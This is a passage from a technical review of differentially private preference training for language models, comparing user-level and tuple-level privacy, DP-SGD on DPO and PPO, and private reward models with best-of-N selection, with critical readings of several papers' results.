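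Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that a cap high enough for everyone requires enough noise to hide the most active person, while a low cap discards data. Half of the Enron senders had two emails or fewer, but one had 5,049. Even without noise, lowering the cap from ten to two raised perplexity from 19.5 to 23.0. With noise, the best of the three caps that Chua and colleagues tried was five at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8, because a weaker guarantee allows more data from each person.

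Charles and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with a 350-million-parameter model and 136 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum. They found that the median number of records per person was a good cap. Clipping by person did at least as well as capping in every Stack Overflow test and in many of the tests on news articles, where each website counted as a person. Both methods improved on the model without fine-tuning. On the news data, Charles and colleagues found that clipping by person did especially well under strict privacy budgets (small ε), but in a later summary of the paper, Ganesh and Charles list wanting more privacy as one of the exceptions to its advantage.

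The guarantees in this larger study are weaker than they look, for two reasons. The privacy calculation for the news data assumed ten times as many websites as there were. The experiments also shuffled the data and took batches in order, while the calculation assumed each batch was an independent random sample. Charles and colleagues consider this acceptable for comparing methods but warn against reporting such figures for a model trained on sensitive data.

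Neither team trained on preferences, so their results are only a rough guide to how much user-level privacy would degrade DPO or a reward model. Preference data would certainly present one of the same difficulties, because it too has fewer people than tuples. If each person in a dataset of Cho and Sun's size supplied eight of its 32,000 tuples, there would be only 4,000 people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* says that private fine-tuning of language models typically needs at least tens of thousands of units.

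### Protecting all of one person's labels

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies user-level privacy only to the labels in preference data. Its adjacent datasets differ in all the labels from one person but have the same prompts and responses. The paper treats the prompts as public and focuses on annotators such as investment advisers, whose choices over many comparisons could reveal their strategies and appetite for risk.

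Randomised response works badly when one person labels several pairs. If each person labels m pairs, each label gets a privacy budget of only ε/m. At ε = 1 and m = 10, the method keeps the true label just 52.5% of the time. By the formula given earlier, a developer needs about 400 such labels to match one noiseless label, so a person's ten labels together are worth about one fortieth of a noiseless label. A single label from the same person at ε = 1 would be worth about a fifth, so the developer would learn more by asking each annotator to label one pair instead of ten.

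Zhang and colleagues' method, AUP-RLHF, averages each person's gradients. It checks whether different people's averages lie close together, removes outliers and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread rather than the full clipping length. In their analysis, the error falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels each person provides. They report that it also outperformed other user-level methods in experiments on sentiment and summarisation.

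The saving depends on people's average gradients being close together, and other evidence suggests that they sometimes aren't. Chua and colleagues examined a closely related algorithm on their email and book data. For most settings, it needed less noise than ordinary per-person clipping only if the averages were within a tenth of the clipping length of one another, but the actual distance was about equal to the clipping length. However, they were fine-tuning a language model, while AUP-RLHF's theory is for a reward model with a single linear layer, whose gradients may cluster more tightly.

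AUP-RLHF could protect the engineer's eight choices between answers, but it gives no guarantee for the eight questions. To protect both, a method would have to hide the full gradients of all eight tuples, as clipping by person does.

### When the tuple is a reasonable unit

Tuple-level privacy is as good as user-level privacy if each person contributes one tuple. A developer can arrange this by keeping one rated conversation per account and one pair from that conversation, then deleting the account IDs, which are no longer needed to group records by person. But this wastes data. Keeping one email per sender, for example, would leave only about 8% of the Enron emails.

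The tuple is also a defensible unit of privacy if the developer never had reliable IDs. Creating them afterwards would mean tracking people across conversations, which might be a bigger intrusion than the one it prevents. The group rule still gives a person with two or three tuples some protection if ε is small. In other cases the record itself is the secret, whoever wrote it. Zhao and colleagues mention confidential exam questions, where the owner needs a guarantee for each question.

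Tuple-level privacy is much harder to justify for a consumer chatbot that people return to every week about the same illness, debt or court case. The company normally has account IDs when it collects the ratings, so it could group the ratings by account before removing the IDs. Tuple-level privacy also poorly suits a small panel of annotators who each judge thousands of pairs, because it hides each judgement but places no useful limit on what the model reveals about their general views.

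Account IDs only approximate people, since some people have two accounts and some families share one. *How to DP-fy Your Data* considers this tolerable because grouping errors weaken the guarantee gradually. If the guarantee for one account is an ε of 1, a person with two accounts has an ε of about 2. A developer that caps each account's tuples can also publish separate guarantees for one tuple and for one account. Someone who rated a single answer could then rely on the stronger per-tuple guarantee, and the engineer with eight tuples would know that the per-account guarantee applies.

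## Adding noise while training the language model itself

Once a developer has chosen the tuple as the unit of privacy, the most direct place to add noise is in training the language model. With DPO, the developer runs DP-SGD on the DPO loss and treats each tuple as one record. With a reward model and PPO, the developer runs DP-SGD at every stage that uses private data.

### The length of a DPO gradient

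DP-SGD requires a limit on how far one tuple can move the model, so the length of each tuple's gradient matters. For a tuple whose annotator chose a1, the gradient is the −βψv that PrivDPO modifies, with v = ∇log π(a1 | x) − ∇log π(a2 | x). This follows from applying the chain rule to the DPO loss −log σ(z), where z is the gap. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which is −ψ, and the gradient of z is βv because training doesn't change the reference model. Since ψ lies between 0 and 1 and β is a constant, often 0.1, any limit on the gradient's length would have to come from v.

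Cho and Sun argue that v is unbounded because ∇log π equals ∇π/π, and π can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the simplest case, the model has a single parameter p, the probability of the breezy answer to the bus driver. The derivative of log p is 1/p, which is 2 when p is 0.5 and 1,000 when p is 0.001.

The same conclusion holds for real language models, but for a different reason. They give a score to every token (a word or part of one) and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. When a token's probability is tiny, the gradient of that probability is tiny too, so the ratio of the two stays finite. With respect to the scores, the gradient of one token's log-probability is never longer than √2, or about 1.41. But the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a 300-token answer can have a gradient hundreds of times as long as a single token's. The chain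 rule also multiplies each term by how strongly the scores change with the model's weights, which has no limit set in advance. Low probability still makes gradients longer, because a token with a probability of 99% contributes at most 0.014, while an unlikely one can contribute 1.41.

### What clipping does to the average

Without a natural limit on gradient length, the developer has to clip the gradients. Suppose four tuples have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −5 for some parameter. Their average is −0.5. Clipping at C = 1 changes the gradients to 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the average becomes +0.5, so the step goes the wrong way. Random noise tends to cancel over thousands of steps, but this error doesn't, because the same kinds of tuple have long gradients each time.

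With DPO, clipping also discards useful information. A clipped gradient is −C · v/‖v‖, which does not depend on ψ, the measure of how wrong the model currently is about a tuple. If ψ is 0.95 for one tuple and 0.05 for another with an equally long v, the first tuple's gradient is 19 times as long in ordinary DPO. DP-SGD shortens both gradients to length C if both are longer than that, so the two tuples have equally large effects on the update.

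A larger clipping threshold C distorts the gradients less, but the noise grows in proportion to C. A smaller C helps only up to a point, because once every gradient is longer than C, halving C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, leaving their ratio unchanged.

PPO has a clipping step of its own, which does a different job. Let ρ be the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Let A be the advantage, a number saying how much better the response was than expected. PPO minimises

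−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good response has become more than 20% likelier, its gradient is zero. Until then the gradient is −ρA · ∇log π(a | x), which contains the same unlimited term as DPO's. At the first update on a new batch ρ is exactly 1, so PPO's clipping has no effect at all. If a bad response has become likelier, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and ρ itself can be large. Cho and Sun conclude that private PPO still needs DP-SGD's clipping of each record.

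### The first private RLHF pipeline

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made the first attempt to apply differential privacy to RLHF. They trained GPT-2 models, all with under a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, and used separate data for each stage of training.

| Stage | What each record holds | Records |
|---|---|---|
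| Supervised fine-tuning | A post and a reference summary | 100,000 |
| Reward model | A preference tuple | 179,000 |
| PPO | A post | 200,000 |

Each stage uses DP-SGD with the same ε and δ. Because the three datasets don't overlap, the whole pipeline has the same ε and δ by parallel composition. This guarantee applies to a person only if all their data is in one of the sets, which Wu and colleagues assume. The alternative is to let people appear in all three sets and divide the privacy budget among the stages.

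The reward model needs noise during its own training, even though PPO adds noise later. It scores every response in every PPO batch, so a single preference tuple could affect all the gradients through it, and the noise in PPO is only enough to hide one post's clipped gradient. The privacy accounting also relies on each record being absent from most batches, but a tuple used to train the reward model can influence every batch. If the reward model is differentially private, using its scores in PPO doesn't weaken the guarantee for the preference tuples, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

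PPO normally generates responses for a batch of prompts and then makes several passes over them, four by default in the software that Wu and colleagues used. These repeated passes also conflict with the usual accounting for DP-SGD, which assumes a fresh random batch at each step. Wu and colleagues cut PPO to one pass and made the batches larger, with no measurable loss in performance. In a simpler task, where GPT-2 learned to complete film reviews positively at ε = 4, the average reward was 2.74 with one pass, 2.73 with four and 2.64 with eight.

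They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, so DP-SGD adds noise to far fewer gradient values.

On the film-review task, GPT-2 Large's score rose from −0.24 to 3.20 at ε = 4, close to the 3.32 it reached without privacy. But the reward model was a ready-made sentiment classifier, so the task involved no human preferences, and the score measures positive sentiment more than good writing. For example, given the opening "I am not a fan of Sean Penn", the private model continued with a string of typed hearts and praise for the film.

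Results were less good for summarisation, which did use preference tuples. The table shows how much the PPO stage changed the average reward, measured by a reward model trained without differential privacy.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.22 | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.09 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.21 | +1.06 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | +0.63 | +0.54 | +0.42 | +0.95 |

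At ε = 1, all three models were worse after PPO than before it. At ε = 4, the two smaller models gained about a fifth to a quarter of what they gained without privacy, and the largest gained more than half. GPT-2 Large did worse as the privacy budget grew, which noise can't explain because a larger budget means less of it. Wu and colleagues suspect poor tuning. They had limited computing power, so they ran private PPO for only one pass through the data, compared with 100 for film reviews.

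Only the reward model's training data contains preference tuples. The noise in the other two stages protects the posts and summaries used there, so a developer using public prompts for PPO wouldn't need noise in that stage to protect the tuples.

### A private version of AdamW

Most developers train language models with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to give each parameter a suitable step size. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) add clipping and noise to this procedure in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. Noise inflates the average of the squares, so their method, DP-AdamW, subtracts an estimate of how much the noise added.

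They tested it with DPO and PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A public reward model scored responses to 300 prompts. These are the scores for Llama with DPO.

| Optimiser | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| DP-SGD | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.65 |

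Chen and colleagues conclude that DP-AdamW beats DP-SGD, that DPO slightly beats PPO, and that an ε between 2 and 5 reduces quality only a little. The first conclusion is of little use for understanding privacy, because AdamW's lead is slightly larger with no noise (0.23) than at ε = 3 (0.20). Using the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for both optimisers may also have put DP-SGD at a disadvantage, because plain gradient descent often needs a much higher rate than AdamW.

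The ε = 0 column is also puzzling. The data can't influence the model at ε = 0, so if these are scores for the model before alignment, they should be identical. But they range from 1.49 to 1.60 across both training methods and three optimisers (the two above and DP-Adam). That spread is more than half the gap between the first two optimisers.

The larger problem is that the published algorithm needs far more noise because it clips the gradient of the whole batch, to length at most C, instead of clipping each tuple's gradient. This can still be private, because replacing one tuple changes the clipped batch gradient by at most 2C. But clipping each tuple's gradient first would limit the change in the average to 2C/256 for the paper's batches of 256, so the published version needs 256 times as much noise. By the formula in the paper's privacy analysis, training for three epochs at ε = 3 would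 need noise of about 7C on every parameter, while the entire clipped gradient has length at most C. An 8-billion-parameter model seems very unlikely to learn as well with that much noise as with none.

Chen and colleagues may have used less noise. They report tracking privacy in their experiments with Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant, although they write in their privacy analysis that their batch sampling limits its use. If the noise did come from that accountant, the reported ε is too low for the published algorithm, because the accountant assumes that one record can shift the clipped gradient by only C. The DPO loss in the paper also omits the reference model. The paper's scores are therefore weak evidence of how much tuple-level privacy reduces performance.

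### A failure at ε = 16

Jiang and colleagues ran DP-SGD on the DPO loss to show why they prefer to protect only the label. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and the model learned almost nothing even at ε = 16, which is a very weak privacy guarantee.

| Measure on held-out tuples | Before DPO | DP-SGD, ε = 16 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.62 |
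| Reward accuracy | 50% (chance) | 55% | 64% |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Changing the clipping length from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference. Jiang and colleagues report similar results for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Pythia-2.8B, and conclude that standard DP-SGD is unsuitable for aligning language models.

The model's size helps explain the result. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.37C in each coordinate, so across 3 billion parameters it forms a vector about 20,000C long, while the 64 clipped gradients in a batch add up to at most 64C. Much of that noise points in directions that hardly affect the model's answers, and some of it cancels over the run's 2,500 steps, but the useful signal is still very weak compared with the noise.

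This baseline also had an advantage over a fully private run because it started from a model tuned with PrivSFT, which uses the text without noise. The ε of 16 therefore covers only the DPO step.

### Much smaller losses elsewhere

As a baseline for their own method, Gao and Yang used DP-SGD for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with a separate half of the tuples for each. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those people preferred in the test data. For Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, the win rate was 37.0% at ε = 2 and 38.7% without privacy. On OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers, Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 59.1% without privacy to 45.8% at ε = 4.

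The two models started from very different levels and trained on different data, so the bigger model's apparently larger drop in performance may not be due to its size. The last column gives the share of the improvement from non-private training that each model kept at ε = 4.

| Model | Data | Untrained | ε = 4 | No privacy | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | TL;DR | 11.6% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 97% |
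| Pythia-2.8B | HH-RLHF | 12.1% | 36.7% | 38.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-2.8B | OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | OpenAssistant | 7.3% | 30.1% | 33.9% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenAssistant | 16.2% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-4B | OpenAssistant | 48.2% | 54.9% | 59.4% | 60% |

On the same data, Llama-3-8B kept about as much of its improvement as Pythia did. The dataset seems to matter more than the model. OpenAssistant has 14,167 tuples, compared with 92,858 in TL;DR and 160,800 in HH-RLHF. Pythia's DPO stage used half the tuples for three epochs in batches of 16, which is about 1,300 steps on OpenAssistant and 15,000 on HH-RLHF. The noise therefore had much less chance to cancel on OpenAssistant.

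The totals also overstate the benefit of private DPO, because supervised fine-tuning produces much of the improvement. On HH-RLHF at ε = 2, fine-tuning alone raised Pythia from 12.1% to 31.5%. DPO then added 5.5 points, compared with 6.7 without privacy. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, DPO added 1.7 points instead of 3.5, so privacy removed about half of its benefit.

Pythia's results barely depend on ε. On HH-RLHF it scored 35.0% at ε = 0.5 and 36.9% at ε = 8. These results can't show whether clipping or noise hurts performance more, because clipping stays the same at every ε and the noise hardly changes either. When Gao and Yang trained small reward models on the same data for their own method, raising the overall ε from 1 to 8 lowered the noise multiplier only from 0.62 to 0.41.

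### Explaining the disagreement

Both teams trained Pythia-2.8B and used HH-RLHF, so neither the model nor the data obviously explains their opposite conclusions. Their DPO settings differ in several other ways.

| Setting | Jiang and colleagues | Gao and Yang (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Reward accuracy | Win rate judged by GPT-4o |
| ε | 16 | 0.5 to 8 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
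| Batch size | 64 | 16 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Clipping length | 1 (also tried 0.1, 10 and 100) | 0.1 (also tried 0.05, 0.5 and 1) |

The privacy budget and batch size should both have favoured Jiang and colleagues. Gao and Yang don't give the noise multiplier for this baseline, but judging by their reward models, it was probably about 0.5 at ε = 2. With a batch of 16, each averaged gradient would then have roughly five times as much noise, relative to the clipping length, as in Jiang and colleagues' training. Clipping probably doesn't explain the difference in results either, since both teams tried clipping lengths of 0.1 and 1.

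The learning rate is the most likely cause. Jiang and colleagues took theirs from the original work on DPO and used it for every method without tuning. Gao and Yang tried six rates, including 5 × 10⁻⁷, and chose 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times higher. Private training with AdamW tends to need a higher rate because AdamW divides each step by a number that noise inflates, which shrinks the useful part of the step. The loss of 0.688 fits this explanation, since the model had improved only slightly from its starting loss of 0.693. If noise had badly damaged the model, its loss would probably have risen above the starting value. Jiang and colleagues could test this explanation by repeating their run at 10⁻⁵.

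Choosing the best of many runs on private data reveals a little about that data. Published values of ε usually leave out this privacy loss, but a fair comparison would also count it.

The choice of measure probably explains some of the gap as well. Unlike reward accuracy, a win rate also depends on fluency and format, which a model can learn from fine-tuning. The two measures diverged in Jiang and colleagues' tests of PrivDPO. At ε = 0.5 on Qwen2.5-3B, PrivDPO trailed ordinary DPO by 5.4 points of reward accuracy, yet GPT-4.1 preferred its responses 48.7% of the time. On Pythia-2.8B, a similar gap in accuracy came with a win rate of only 40.2%. Neither team reports both measures for DP-SGD, so it is unclear how a judge would have rated Jiang and colleagues' private model, or whether Gao and Yang's learned to rank responses.

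The papers also conflict on whether DP-SGD is practical for large models. DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary DPO in Jiang and colleagues' tests. They also write that it can't be combined with sharding, which splits a model's weights and gradients across several processors, because clipping needs each tuple's complete gradient in one place. Their 3-billion-parameter model needed more than 80 gigabytes on every processor, and larger ones ran out of memory. Gao and Yang combined DP-SGD with sharding for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used ghost clipping, which computes the length of each tuple's gradient without storing the gradient, but their batch for Llama-3-8B still held only four tuples, far fewer than is best for private training.

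## Adding noise only to the reward model

When a developer trains the language model with DP-SGD, the noise affects every trained parameter, and there may be billions of them. Cho and Sun keep the language model unchanged and use DP-SGD to train a reward model with about two thousand parameters. They then use it to select the best of several answers from the reference model.

### From frozen features to a chosen answer

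The method has four steps.

1. Take a pretrained language model, the backbone, and freeze its weights. For any prompt and response, the backbone computes a list of d numbers, the features φ(x, a). In Gemma-2B-IT, the small open Google model that Cho and Sun use, d is 2,048.
2. Add a linear head that turns the features into a score, r(x, a) = w · φ(x, a) + b.
3. Train w and b with DP-SGD on all the preference tuples, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
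4. For each new prompt, sample N answers from the reference model, score them with the head and return the highest-scoring one.

The number b cancels when the loss subtracts one response's score from the other's, so the data never influence it. DP-SGD still adds noise to b, but this noise shifts every score equally and doesn't change their ranking.

Step 4 is best-of-N selection. If there are only a few possible answers, as in a system that recommends items from a fixed list, the developer can instead compute the tuned policy exactly from its formula, because the sum Z(x) has few terms.

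Only step 3 uses the private tuples, so one training run can use all of them and the whole privacy budget. A pipeline that adds noise to both the reward model and PPO has to split either the tuples or the budget between the two stages if both draw on the same preference data.

### A gradient with a known limit

As in any linear reward model, one tuple's gradient is the difference between the two responses' features times the probability that the model gave to the other verdict, which is at most 1. If no feature vector is longer than L, the triangle inequality gives

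length of gradient ≤ ‖φ(x, a1) − φ(x, a2)‖ ≤ ‖φ(x, a1)‖ + ‖φ(x, a2)‖ ≤ 2L.

For example, take L = 1 and features (0.6, 0.8) for the cautious answer to the bus driver and (0.8, −0.6) for the breezy one. Their difference is (−0.2, 1.4), which has length 1.41. If the model gave the annotator's verdict a probability of 23%, the gradient has length 0.77 × 1.41, or 1.09. It can reach the limit of 2 only if the two feature vectors point in opposite directions and the model was certain of the wrong verdict.

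DPO gradients have no such limit. With the linear head, a developer can set DP-SGD's clipping length C to 2L and never clip a gradient, which leaves random noise as the only distortion. But the noise is proportional to C, so this choice adds a lot of noise relative to the gradients if most of them are much shorter than 2L.

Cho and Sun set the clipping threshold C to 2L in their synthetic tests but to 1.0 in the language-model test, for which they give no L. Gemma's last normalisation layer scales a 2,048-number vector to a length of about 45 before learned weights rescale it. Unless Cho and Sun shortened the features afterwards, most gradients were probably well above 1.0 and were clipped. The language-model test therefore probably doesn't examine their main argument for moving the noise to the reward model, which is that clipping rarely matters there.

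### Why choosing an answer costs no privacy

In step 4, the reference model generates the answers without using the tuples, and the head is the output of a private procedure. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is therefore post-processing, so the head's tuple-level guarantee also covers every answer chosen this way.

The developer can also change N, publish the head, or use it to rank answers from several public models under the same guarantee, but only if neither the backbone nor the reference model has learned from the private tuples. Picking N by checking results on private held-out tuples would need separate privacy accounting because, as Lin and colleagues note, post-processing doesn't cover fresh access to private data.

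The head can only choose among answers sampled from the reference model, so the result can't be better than the best sample. But even a badly trained head will return an answer that the reference model wrote.

### How much quality the noise costs in theory

Cho and Sun measure quality by the objective that preference training maximises, reward minus the KL penalty. They write η for 1/β, so a small η means a high penalty and a cautious policy. The lost quality is the gap between the best possible policy and the one that the private reward model implies, with the true reward judging both. With high probability it is at most

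ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of tuples. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy.

The proof first shows that the lost quality is at most η times the average squared error of the reward model. The error is squared because the objective is smooth and flat at the best policy, so a small change to the policy in any direction lowers it very little. Limited data contributes about d/n to the squared error. The noise needed to hide one tuple among n shifts the head's parameters by an amount that scales as 1/(nε), and squaring this gives the n²ε² in the second term.

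The bound assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the frozen features, that the features of competing responses differ in every one of the d directions, and that no policy under consideration makes an answer more than a fixed number of times likelier than the reference model does. The bound also covers only the exact formula for the policy, so it doesn't apply to best-of-N, which Cho and Sun use for language models and which has no η.

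### The lower bound and its three regimes

Cho and Sun also prove a limit on every private method. For ε up to 1 and a fixed η, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than about

max{ d/n, min( 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) ) }.

For the privacy part, they imagine d equally common kinds of prompt, only one of which reveals anything about people's preferences. In one world people prefer a1 on those prompts, and in another they prefer a2. Only about n/d of the tuples help distinguish the two worlds, and privacy limits how much so few tuples can change the output. Any private method will therefore sometimes pick the wrong world.

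Comparing the two bounds gives three regimes.

| Number of tuples, n | Upper bound | Does the lower bound match? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/ε² | d/n | Yes, and privacy costs little |
| Between d/ε and 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | Yes, and privacy is the main cost |
| Below both d/ε and 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | Not in general |

In the middle row, privacy dominates the loss, and no private method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. This regime exists only if d/ε is smaller than 1/ε², so ε must be below 1/d. The head in the language-model experiment has 2,049 parameters, so ε would have to be below about 0.0005. The developer would also need more than d² tuples, about 4.2 million. At ε = 0.0001, the regime runs from about 20 million to 100 million tuples.

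The experiment used 32,000 tuples and values of ε from 0.5 to 2. Since 1/ε² is then at most 4, the experiment falls in the top row, where the formula gives a privacy term at most 1/8,000 the size of the other term. The synthetic tests, with d between 3 and 9 and ε at 0.5 or more, do not reach the middle row either. The proof that the method is optimal when privacy dominates therefore does not apply to any of the published experiments.

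### What the hidden constants conceal

The synthetic results show that the constants have a large effect. With d = 7, n = 1,000 and η = 1, the privacy term in the formula is one thousandth of the other term when ε = 1. Raising ε to 2 should therefore barely change the loss, but the measured loss fell from about 0.043 to 0.020. If the loss has the form a + b/ε², those two values give a ≈ 0.012 and b ≈ 0.031, so privacy accounted for roughly 70% of the loss at ε = 1.

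This is partly because the short formula leaves out λ, the average squared difference between two responses' features in the direction where they differ least. Two feature vectors of length at most L differ by at most 2L, and that variation is spread over d directions, so λ can't exceed 4L²/d. The full proof divides the privacy term by λ² and the other term by λ. As d grows, λ shrinks and the privacy term grows faster than it does in the short formula.

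The theorem also requires at least (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ) tuples, where ρ is the chance that the bound fails. With the largest possible λ, this becomes 8d · log(d/ρ). For 2,048 features and 95% confidence, that is about 174,000 tuples, more than five times as many as the experiment had, so the upper bound does not strictly apply to that experiment.

The optimality claim has a related gap, because the upper and lower bounds apply to somewhat different problems. In the example used to prove the lower bound, the features differ in only one direction, so λ is zero, which the upper bound's assumptions rule out. The bounds agree on how the loss depends on n and ε, but they agree on how it depends on d only if λ is treated as a constant.

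### Tests on synthetic data

Cho and Sun compared their method with two others, DP-DPO and DP-RLHF, on synthetic data with a known true reward and few enough actions to compute the exact policy. DP-DPO applies DP-SGD to the DPO loss. DP-RLHF trains a private reward model on half of the tuples and a private policy on the other half, using a PPO-like update that generates no new answers. All three methods used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and Cho and Sun ran each setting 30 times.

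With strong regularisation (η = 0.5) and 1,000 tuples, the average loss was 0.024 for the private reward model, 0.059 for DP-RLHF and 0.270 for DP-DPO. The unchanged reference policy would have had a loss of about 0.056, so DP-DPO's loss was almost five times as high as with no training.

The ranking depends heavily on η. At η = 1 with 1,000 tuples, the private reward model and DP-DPO tied at about 0.043. At η = 2, the private reward model did worse than DP-DPO with 100 tuples (0.323 versus 0.176) but better with 1,000 (0.070 versus 0.093). The next table shows the share of runs that ended with a policy worse than the reference.

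| η | Tuples | Private reward model | DP-DPO | DP-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Cho and Sun describe reward learning as a buffer between the noise and the policy. This buffer worked well with 1,000 tuples, but with only 100, training on the private reward model usually left the policy worse than no training would have.

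A simple calculation may explain why η matters so much. Suppose the DP-DPO policy is log-linear, meaning that it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of weighted features. Its best weights are then η times those of the reward model. Noise of size s in the reward weights causes a loss of about ηs². The same noise in the policy weights is equivalent to an error of s/η in the reward, so it causes a loss of about s²/η. The reward model therefore has the smaller loss when η is below 1, the two tie at 1, and DP-DPO has the smaller loss above 1. This matches the results except at η = 2 with plenty of data. If the assumption holds, the two methods solve the same problem with weights on different scales, and rescaling DP-DPO's weights should remove much of the difference.

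The clipping length C also put both baselines at a disadvantage. Cho and Sun tried C = L, 2L and 4L at η = 0.5, and both baselines got worse as C increased. This answers the objection that a larger C would help them, but the main comparison used 2L even though L worked better, and they tested no value below L.

### The test on human preferences

For the language-model test, Cho and Sun took 40,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, trained on 32,000 and kept 8,000 for testing. Every method started from Gemma-2B-IT and had the same target ε, with a δ of 0.00001. Each figure is how often a method ranked the response people preferred above the other one, averaged over three runs.

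| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| DP-RLHF | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| DP-DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. The standard deviations range from 0.5 to 1.7 points, so variation between random seeds does not explain the lead of about six points over DP-RLHF, but it could explain the rise from 58.9% to 59.7%.

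Cho and Sun attribute the flat results to the frozen features. Less noise can't help a linear head find information that the features don't contain. The noise also changed less than ε did. A rough calculation from the published settings puts the noise multiplier at about 1.2 for ε = 0.5 and 0.7 for ε = 2. The paper doesn't include the score of the same head trained without noise, which would show directly how much the noise lowered performance.

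### Is the comparison fair?

The reward model ranks two responses by its learned scores, while DP-DPO and DP-RLHF use a different measure, the total log-probability that the trained language model assigns to each response. Cho and Sun explain that HH-RLHF has no true reward to check against and that these baselines don't output a reward, so they gave every method the same task and let each use its own score.

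Raw log-probability is a poor score for DPO, however, because DPO trains the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. Most of the raw value comes from the reference model and from the response's length, since each extra token makes a response less probable. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the other −80. If training raises the preferred response to −118 and lowers the other to −82, the model has learned the right preference, but raw log-probability still ranks the other response higher.

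Both baselines' scores are nearly constant, as one would expect if the reference model largely determined them. Gemma's score before any training would show how much the baselines had learned, but the paper doesn't report it. Ranking by the change in log-probability would be even better, and would take little extra work because the training code already computes the reference model's log-probabilities for the training pairs.

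Another experiment suggests that a fairer measure would narrow the gap without closing it. Jiang and colleagues scored DP-SGD by the change in log-probability, also on HH-RLHF, and got 55% at ε = 16. That is still below 59%, despite a far weaker privacy guarantee. But they used a different model and probably too low a learning rate, so the comparison is rough.

The methods also train very different numbers of parameters: 2,049 for the head and 102,400 for each private policy, which uses low-rank adaptation only in the network's last block. With equal noise per parameter, the noise vector is about seven times as long for a policy as for the head, while clipping allows the same maximum signal for both. Cho and Sun acknowledge that they didn't match parameter counts, because they wanted to compare each method in its natural private form. That is reasonable for a developer choosing between complete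 methods, and the small head is a real advantage of their method. But the test can't separate the benefit of learning a reward from the benefit of training fewer parameters.

A more basic limitation is that the finished system has to answer people's questions rather than rank existing responses. Cho and Sun show generated answers for only one prompt, a request for a company founder's phone number. They sampled half of the candidates at a low temperature, which favours predictable wording, and half at a higher one, then used the head trained at ε = 1 to choose among them. The system returned an invented phone number when there were 2 or 4 candidates and declined when there were 8, 16 or 32.

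The example is meant to illustrate selection, not to serve as a benchmark, and it does illustrate it. If the reference model declined 15% of the time, a pool of two answers would contain at least one refusal 28% of the time, and a pool of eight 73% of the time. One prompt can't show how often the head picks well. A head that is right on 59% of test pairs would pick the preferred of two answers only 59% of the time, assuming it did as well on Gemma's own answers. The missing experiment would have people or a strong model compare best-of-N answers with those of the private policies and the untrained reference model.

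### Adding noise when choosing the answer

A developer could instead train the reward model without noise and add noise when selecting each answer. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) proposes two ways to do this.

The paper is ambiguous about what it protects. It defines adjacent datasets as those that differ in "a single individual's data", which sounds like user-level privacy. But the amount of noise depends on Δ, the most any one training point can change any reward score, and the attack that motivates the paper targets one preference example. The guarantee is therefore tuple-level, unless each person supplied only one tuple or the developer defines Δ to cover everything a person contributed.

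Their simpler method, PrivBoN, adds random noise of scale 2Δ/ε to each candidate's score and returns the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of choosing a candidate proportional to

exp(score × ε/(2Δ)).

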